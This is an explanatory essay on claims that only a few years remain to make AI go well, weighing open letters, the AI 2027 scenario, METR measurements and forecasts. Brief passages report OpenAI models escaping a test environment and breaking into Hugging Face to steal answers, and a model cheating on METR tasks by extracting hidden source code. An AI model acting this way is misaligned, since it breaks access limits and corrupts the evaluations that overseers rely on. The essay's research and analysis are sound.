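# The claim that only a few years remain to make AI go well, and how people and governments respond to it

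## What is the claim that only a few years remain, and where did it come from?

Many people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) believe that only a few years remain to make sure the technology turns out well. They therefore urge others to act now, whether by joining the work, passing a law or slowing down. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in July 2026 in the press release for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI "may give us only a few years". He added that nobody can improvise institutions halfway through such a change, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

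### Four claims in one

Korinek's two sentences contain four separate claims, which together make up the urgency claim. He says that AI powerful enough to transform the economy may come within a few years. He also says that the window for action, meaning the period in which a given action can still change the outcome, closes once the transformation is under way. He assumes that acting now would work, in his case that new institutions would make a difference if people started building them today. Finally, he assumes that "we", which includes the reader, have a duty to begin.

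The forecast date can be right even if the rest of the claim is wrong. Suppose AI that can do most office work arrives in 2029, and consider a civil servant who drafts unemployment law. Her country may be able to rewrite its benefit rules just as well in 2032 as in 2027, so 2029 is not a deadline. Or there is a deadline, but parliament is too divided to pass any draft of hers in time. Or a good draft would pass and would help, but a more experienced colleague is already writing it, so the duty falls on him.

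The chance to make AI go well can end well before the technology arrives, since a treaty may take longer to negotiate than a machine takes to build. People can also have a duty to prepare without knowing the date, just as they insure a house without predicting a fire. Evidence about when the technology will arrive therefore doesn't settle how long people have to act or whether they should prepare.

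### The vocabulary

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Useful timelines give probabilities over a range of dates, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A deadline, by contrast, is a date or number of years that someone publicly announces as the end of the window for making AI go well.

The level in question is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), an account of one well-known forecast, calls AGI "a fuzzy term". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, has used it for systems that match humanity's best at almost any task. That is a much higher bar than matching most people at most work, so a forecaster who uses it will give a later date than one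 who uses the lower bar, even if both expect the same progress.

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. A system could pass every test for AGI but change little if nobody deployed it, and a narrower system could change a great deal. Superintelligence, which would come later, means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

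The claim that a window is closing rests on the belief that some mistakes with AI would be permanent or very hard to reverse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse once the world has reached it, such as one government's unshakeable control over everyone else, or a population of AI systems that nobody can switch off. If societies could undo every mistake with AI afterwards, as they have undone bad tax laws, a short timeline would matter much less.

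### Urgency before the short dates

Impatience and optimism about AI are old. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) recalls that the four scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer. Two long collapses in funding followed. People were also describing the moment as decisive for AI well before anyone attached a short timeline to it. A 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, *It's make or break time for artificial intelligence*, made an argument about fairness and who should own personal data.

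People now name a shorter period than they once did. An essay at Our World in Data, a publication on long-run trends, uses the older timescale. Its author thought it plausible that transformative AI could arrive "in our, or our children's, lifetimes". That timescale gives a reader a reason to care about the subject but hardly any reason to change jobs this year. Five public texts, two from 2023, one from 2025 and two from July 2026, show how it shortened to "a few years".

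### The two letters of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and developers would help policymakers set up regulators, audits and liability for harm. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signers, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter now has 31,810 signers.

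The six months are the length of the proposed pause, not an estimate of the time left, and the letter gives no date for the arrival of AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) comes closest to giving one. It says the staff worked on the assumption that AGI is possible "and sooner than many expected", though they might be wrong. It also concedes that the governance they wanted would take longer than six months to build, and says the pause was meant to gather the political will for it. The letter itself quotes a remark by OpenAI that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and answers, "That point is now." It doesn't say when it would be too late to begin such caution.

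The same FAQs give reasons for caution about the signatures. The institute's staff drafted the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signers first saw it when they were asked to sign. Pranksters added false names after the text leaked early. Some genuine signers later qualified their support, which the staff accepted.

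Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, cut the message to one sentence. Its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

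The sentence has no date or time window, and it isn't addressed to anyone in particular. Its organisers wanted to make an awkward subject easier to discuss and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared the worry. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". He was defending against the charge of acting too soon, which shows that the public argument in May 2023 was still far from Korinek's fear of acting too late.

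### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was the first of the five texts to name a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had left because he thought the company reckless, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It tells the story, in dated chapters, of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. *AI 2027* calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. In the story, an AI that equals the best human programmers appears in March 2027, one that equals the best AI researchers in August, and a superintelligence in December.

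AI 2027 gets those nine months by estimating how long human researchers alone would need for each step, then shortening that time according to how much the AI systems of that moment would speed up the work. It expresses the speed-up as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, the part of AI progress that comes from better methods rather than more hardware. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. At a multiplier of 100, research that would have taken people five to ten years takes 18 to 37 days. If this is right, almost all the calendar time for laws, treaties and safety research comes before AI research is automated.

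In the forecast, fictional AI systems take a year to go from working as research engineers to being better than every human at everything. The authors think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years. A five-year transition would be a hard but ordinary political problem, whereas a ten-week one would be over before most parliaments had held a hearing.

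In the story, the time to make AI go well runs out before the technology arrives. In October 2027, a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to shelve a system that their own safety team suspects of working against them, while the Chinese company is two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which they race on and one in which they slow down.

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, was officially meant to prompt argument. Its website says the text is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and the project offered prizes for rival scenarios and $100 to anyone who found an error. Even so, the year in the title works as a deadline. In November 2025 the project added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been the forecasters' modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year,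 while the median is the year by which the probability reaches one half. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and spreads the other 80 per cent evenly over 2028 to 2050, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2036, and someone who hears only the title will wrongly plan for 2027.

The call to action came later, in July 2026, when the same team published a sequel. *Introducing Plan A* presents the sequel as a wish list and a road map rather than another prediction.

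### The two statements of July 2026

Korinek organised "We Must Act Now", of 13 July 2026, with three other economists: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed at the start, and nearly 2,000 had signed within days. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists signers from the political left (Paul Krugman) and right (Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen). PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, ten people from Anthropic and six from OpenAI also signed.

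The statement says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. Its last sentence, which the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces, calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

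"A few years" is Korinek's own interpretation. The statement that nearly 2,000 people signed describes a possibility within ten years. Retellings quickly dropped the hedge, and the headline of The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* describes the window as "closing fast". People with quite modest expectations of AI could sign the four-sentence statement. Daron Acemoglu, a laureate who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, signed it and told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that he thought 10 per cent job displacement within a decade was likely. The organisers' case for haste rests more on uncertainty about what is coming than on any date. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog, and Korinek argued that institutions take so long to build that anyone who waits for a clear view will start too late.

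Görgen, who advises the Brazilian government, objects that the signers demand immediate action from everyone without assigning anyone a specific obligation. They don't say who would pay for the guardrails or who would control the institutions. The complaint is fair, because "policymakers must act" doesn't give any particular policymaker a duty they could be held to.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, is narrower and is addressed to a specific audience. Its signers work at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. When it was published, OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts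 AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

The blogger Zvi reprints an open letter by employees of frontier AI labs in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country will slow down alone, because its competitors would not, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

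This is the same mechanism as in "AI 2027", AI that speeds up AI research, but without the dates. Some signers gave dates in their own statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems, plausible within two years. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he did not know "whether or when" a slowdown might become necessary, and that having no plan for one would be negligent. Both signed the same text, but only Wolfe's case for it depends on a short timeline.

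About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, as did 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Zvi quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The signers know the systems better than outsiders do, but they were not rebelling against their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

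Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter was far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as widely as experts disagree about AI, somebody would close the bridge at once. Zvi would also have preferred stronger wording, but he defends the vagueness because it let people who disagree about when, or whether, to intervene sign the same letter.

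His defence applies to all five texts. Five authors could agree on months, while the thousands who signed the other four texts could agree on ten years, on "close", or on no timeframe at all. A long list of signatures is good evidence that many informed people accept the cautious sentence above it, but poor evidence for any particular date. Estimates shrank from lifetimes to years mostly in what individual signers and authors said for themselves, not in the joint texts. Common Dreams reports that by September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, was telling interviewers that the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028.

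### Who has to do what

The same shortage of time produces different requests for different listeners, and a request that makes sense for one can be useless for another.

The public mostly hears that it should pay attention and lend its support. The Center for AI Safety's sentence is one such appeal. Another is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which more than 130,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly backs it. These conditions don't depend on how soon superintelligence could arrive.

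Possible recruits face a bigger request than other audiences, because it concerns their working lives. "We Must Act Now" is partly an effort by economists to recruit other economists, whose first task is to understand a subject that few of them have studied. Holden Karnofsky's essay "Call to Vigilance" is an earlier appeal to people who might do something about AI. The date matters a lot to recruits, because starting a six-year doctorate makes little sense if only three years remain.

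Lawmakers and officials can bind others, so they are asked for rules and agreements, such as the moratorium of 2023 and the international effort of 2026. They are also urged to speed up AI development. According to the race narrative, a rival, usually China, will win a decisive advantage unless one's own side builds advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) is the best-known argument of this kind that starts from a short timeline. A legislator can therefore accept that advanced AI is coming soon and that little time remains to act, and still not know whether to slow development or speed it up.

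Rival companies could act faster than the claim's other audiences. The pause letter went to them first, and in September 2026 they received another letter, from the legislators behind three state AI safety laws. The legislators called on the companies, "given the urgency", to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). The companies' own staff had already explained why such appeals tend to fail. A company may accept the date, the window and the value of slowing down, but still deny that it has a duty to slow down first.

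## How good is the evidence that only a few years remain?

There is far more evidence about the arrival date than about any of the other three parts of the urgency claim. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can finish, AI companies track how much their models speed up their own research, and forecasters extrapolate from both. In late 2026 most of these figures point to fast progress. But they mainly describe programming and AI research, and people who disagree about dates often disagree about how well those results apply to other work, or about what would count as arrival.

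### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of its hundred-odd tasks, and runs an AI system on each task six times. It fits a curve to the results that gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to one half. A two-hour horizon means the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The system usually needs much less time than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

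*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the doubling time of the horizon at about seven months since 2019. After METR revised its task set in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. A two-hour horizon would take two and a half years to reach a 40-hour working week at the older rate and about 16 months at the newer one. The post's author expected the faster growth to end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, took up a large share of the companies' computing power.

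METR's tasks can no longer show which rate holds for the newest models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A system that finishes nearly everything in the set could have a horizon of 20 hours or of 200. Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

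Even if METR's measurements were perfect, its tests would still differ from ordinary work. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project rather than an engineer who knows it well. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test on it. It warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do a professional's day of work.

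Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is large and growing. He compares METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the systems can complete only far shorter tasks in real research work. At 80 per cent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or "AI 2027" implied. This is the best evidence against very short timelines, because it comes from the kind of work that would have to speed up. But Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed figures, and the strongest evidence for very short timelines comes from Anthropic.

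Low scores on hard new tests are weaker evidence, because they can rise within months. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a set of professional tasks, from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12 per cent. In March 2026 the best model scored even lower, about 0.5 per cent, on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with software that OpenAI had designed for it, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

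### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August 2026 the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold. In September it still found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. That was a serious point in the sceptics' favour, because the company had good commercial reasons to advertise its models' abilities, yet it had looked for the effect and not found it.

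METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 staff and examined scores for unreleased models. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and Zvi reprints its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

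The number comes largely from an index of many benchmark scores, an index Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses widen the range to between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also doubts its own measure, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

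METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports informal polls in which Anthropic staff said that the most capable internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for questions that people find hard to answer accurately. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, so a twelvefold gain for one programmer is compatible with a twofold gain for the company.

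Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but readers then have to trust METR on whether anything will stop the acceleration, which is the question that matters most for the next few years. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work and is not confident in its answer.

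Anthropic then changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The technical report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model has probably not met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met it, although it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

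So the September finding is no longer much of an argument against short timelines. The newer evidence supports the claim that research sped up at one leading company, over one year, with people still directing the work. It is much weaker evidence on whether the pace will keep rising, which makes a large difference to timelines. If AI doubles the speed of research once and it stays there, ten years of progress at the old rate takes five years. If the speed doubles again every year, the same progress takes about two and a half.

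### Which AI is due, and when

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", forecasts when what it calls the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August 2026 the group published a simple way to estimate the date. The method takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder. The result must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of roughly May 2028.

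The weak point is today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound. With that figure and the same doubling time, the date moves to spring 2030. Responses to an April survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Changing only the estimate of today's speed-up therefore moves the date by two and a half years.

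The group also extrapolates from METR's horizons and from the revenue of AI companies, and finds it somewhat reassuring that all three methods give similar dates. The agreement is some evidence, but the methods all rely on the same few years of rapid growth, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked parameters that suited their existing views. Brendan Halstead, one of the three authors, lowers the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent to allow for what the model leaves out, so even a member of a team known for short timelines gives a 40 per cent chance that it will take longer.

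These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no new laws, voluntary pauses or other deliberate slowdowns. If someone persuades a government to slow AI down, that does not prove the forecasts wrong, because they describe what would happen without a slowdown.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, has published much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that is 80 per cent. This implies that the experts see roughly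 a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so their median date without that assumption would be later.

The forecasts of an Automated Coder in 2028 and of AGI in 2050, as the panel defines it, could both be right. An AI could replace every programmer at OpenAI and still be worse than the top tenth of diplomats or psychotherapists, and one such occupation would be enough to delay AGI under the panel's definition. The disagreement is about how long the gap between the two milestones will last. The AI Futures Project expects automated programming to speed up AI research, and the faster research to produce an AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. A median of 2050 makes sense only for someone who expects that process to be slow or to start late.

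Live Science quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may one day date the arrival of AGI to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Astra nearly completed, says the result does not prove that Astra is AGI.

### Soon, or much later

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, has a separate argument for paying special attention to the next few years. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, which uses evidence up to the end of 2024, he observes that each year companies were using four times as much compute to train AI models and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient. Sustaining these trends takes a growing share of the world's money and researchers, and he expects them to run into limits around 2028 to 2032. He concludes that, roughly, either AGI arrives within about five years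 or progress slows significantly.

Todd estimates that the efficiency of AI chips doubles every two years. If nothing else changes, fourfold annual growth in compute then requires spending on training to grow about 2.8-fold a year, or about 180-fold in five years. Revenue has paid for a good deal of this so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. But a company that starts with $10 billion in annual revenue, as Anthropic roughly did in 2026, and keeps growing tenfold a year would reach $100 trillion in four years, close to the output of the whole world economy. The growth has to slow at some point, even if Todd is wrong about the years.

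His conclusion follows only if progress depends mainly on growth in compute and research labour, that growth reaches its limits at about the time he says, and no other source of progress then takes over. The first assumption would be wrong if a new method produced large gains without more spending, or if progress kept its pace through several years of stalled investment. If companies were still quadrupling compute in 2034 without having reached AGI, his dates for the limits would be wrong.

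METR's report casts most doubt on the assumption that nothing else takes over. If AI already does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, a shortage of human researchers might not slow the company down in 2030, even if its AI falls well short of AGI. The AI would still need chips for its experiments, so the limit on compute would remain. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd himself described three outcomes rather than two: a fast scenario with AGI around 2028 to 2030, a slower one in which an automated AI researcher arrives in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last several decades if compute becomes too expensive.

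His argument doesn't show that AGI will arrive before the limits do, since a sceptic who thinks current methods will never reach AGI can accept every premise and still expect the plateau. But it does mean that a sensible forecast should put a lot of probability on the years before 2032 and much less on each year after. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 45 per cent chance by the end of 2032 and add one percentage point for each year after that. The median would be 2037, but nearly half the probability would fall in the next six years, and a person who planned around 2037 would miss that.

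### How the forecasts have changed

Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. Eli Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo later forecast the Automated Coder for late 2029, then brought that forward to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Medians for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus have moved later. In July 2026 they were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032, about four years later, for the more strictly defined "first general AI system".

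The AI Futures Project has also compared "AI 2027" with what has happened, and found that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75 per cent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. The group thinks its chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was nearly right. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate, since China does not seem to have merged its AI projects as predicted. Public attention to AI also hardly changed, as measured by the survey the group had chosen.

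The authors gave these grades to their own scenario, and they had to revise one of its starting values. They now believe that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario, which makes progress since then harder to grade. Zvi, writing after METR's November report, interprets a doubled pace at Anthropic as several months ahead of "AI 2027". The August grades and Zvi's interpretation use different measures, and neither is precise enough to show whether AI progress is ahead of the scenario or behind it.

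More cautious forecasters have also been wrong, mostly by expecting too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. According to Zvi, METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

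The panel's late date therefore deserves somewhat less weight, though its record on benchmarks weakens it less than it first seems to. People can underestimate test scores and still be right that passing tests is very different from doing every office job. The shortest forecasts also deserve less weight, since "AI 2027" predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what could be measured. The record is good enough to rule out confidence that transformative AI is decades away, but too uneven to support a particular year.

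### What an arrival date says about the window

How long people have to act depends on what would end their chance to do so, and those who say only a few years remain usually have one of three mechanisms in mind.

The time left to make AI go well could run out soonest if AI research is automated, as in "AI 2027". Rodriguez warns that as AI systems build their successors faster, people have less time to check that each new model is safe before it starts building the next. Todd estimates that a company with an automated researcher could run the equivalent of 10 million of them, and cites an estimate by the research group Forethought that five years of progress in one year is quite plausible. At that speed, in the 18 months a regulator might need to write a rule, AI would advance as much as it would have in seven and a half years at the old rate.

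No one has observed anything like a very fast transition, and forecasters disagree about how likely one is. In August the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the odds after adding to its model the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better methods.

AI can lock in power only if someone deploys a capable enough system while nobody else has a comparable one. Todd warns that a single company could end up with an AI workforce larger than the entire human one, and that dictators could use AI agents to make their rule permanent. He thinks the most pivotal moments will probably come when someone first deploys systems powerful enough to do this. If several rivals reached that level within months of each other, they might be unable to dominate one another. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading Chinese models are about seven months behind the American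 ones. There are no measurements to settle whether a seven-month lead would be decisive.

Even without AGI, an entrenched industry could shorten the time left to make AI go well. Revenue that multiplies several times a year creates investors, employees and customers who would lose from a strict law, and Anthropic is already preparing to sell shares to the public. This growth makes restriction harder each year, but rarely impossible. Governments have restricted large industries before, as they did with asbestos and leaded petrol, though only after decades of use and much avoidable harm.

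Much could still be done after AGI arrived. Todd expects unusually valuable opportunities to continue for one to ten years afterwards, while AI spreads through the economy. Governments could still decide how to share the gains or what legal protection to give digital minds, and AI might help with some of that work. He also suggests delaying projects that advanced AI could do better in five to ten years. Other work can't wait, because a company can't regain sole possession of its most powerful model after thieves copy it, and better monitoring doesn't help once a system has escaped human control.

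A short timeline can be a reason to drop a plan. If a treaty takes four years to negotiate and must be in force before AI research is fully automated in mid-2028, negotiations needed to start by mid-2024. An official who believes that date should put more effort into measures that take months, such as better security at AI companies, while one who expects full automation in 2035 still has time for the treaty.

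## How does a forecast become a reason to join now?

An official who expects AI research to be fully automated in 2028 can act on that forecast in their current job. Most people who hear the same forecast would have to change jobs to act on it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, tries to persuade some of them to do so.

The dates of the organisation's texts matter because both AI and the advice have changed. Benjamin Todd's primer for the organisation is undated but describes AI as it was around the end of 2024. In March 2025 the organisation announced that it would focus on AGI. Todd described his three scenarios in an interview in May 2026, and in July the manager of the job board stopped listing roles for experienced people in several fields outside AI. All four came before METR's November report on Anthropic.

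### From a forecast to a career

Todd's primer, published by 80,000 Hours, starts from the chance that AGI sets off a technological explosion before 2030, meaning something like a century of progress in under ten years. He doesn't put a number on the chance, but calls it high enough to act on. The fastest route he describes is AI that does AI research. In a slower one, AI earns money that pays for more chip factories, which make more AI possible.

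He then argues that such a change would be dangerous, and ranks loss of human control first among the problems, ahead of concentrated power and new biological weapons. Only a few thousand people worked full time on these risks when he wrote, compared with millions on issues such as climate change. A field with so few people leaves many valuable tasks undone. Finally, he says there are hundreds of open jobs, most of them not technical, and concludes that anyone able to help with AI would probably do more good in that work than in any other.

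The argument for joining now requires only a modest probability of early AGI. Suppose a nurse who moved into AI policy would do 20 times as much good as she would in nursing if AGI arrives before 2030, and none otherwise. If she gives early AGI a 10 per cent chance, the expected value of switching (the average weighted by probability) is twice that of staying.

This helps to explain why the advice stayed the same when the forecast date changed. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030". It now refers to AGI "within the next decade", and a footnote explains that the staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than earlier, though they give neither period more than half the probability. Nobody there concluded that joining had become less urgent. That is consistent, but it depends heavily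 on the nurse's factor of 20, which nobody can measure.

The conclusion also only gives someone who wants to do as much good as possible a reason to prefer one job to another. It doesn't show that the nurse wrongs anybody by staying in hers. To show that she has a duty to switch, Todd would need a further premise about how much people owe to strangers or future generations, and he doesn't argue for one in the primer.

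He qualifies his advice, writing that not everyone should work on AI, that AGI may not come soon, and that some people are far better placed or motivated to do something else. He suggests that people with work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field before they apply for jobs. Those who can't switch now can, he says, donate or prepare to switch later. He adds that anyone still undecided might try AI work for five years, since they could probably return to their old career afterwards.

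In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board writes that the year's new models show "we are entering an all-hands-on-deck situation". 80,000 Hours therefore dropped mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change from the board. It kept junior roles in those fields, partly in the hope that people would learn skills there and later bring them to AI. Few users will notice, since about 88 per cent already clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI.

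The manager concedes that effort outside AI produces results much more reliably, but argues that the urgency and importance of AI outweigh this. The announcement includes no estimate of either. It also calls a plateau in AI progress "very unlikely", although Todd's scenarios two months earlier had included a plateau of several decades. The evidence of faster research at one company doesn't justify that much confidence, because the limits on money and chips remain. The manager admits that the decision could be wrong and links to other job boards for people who disagree.

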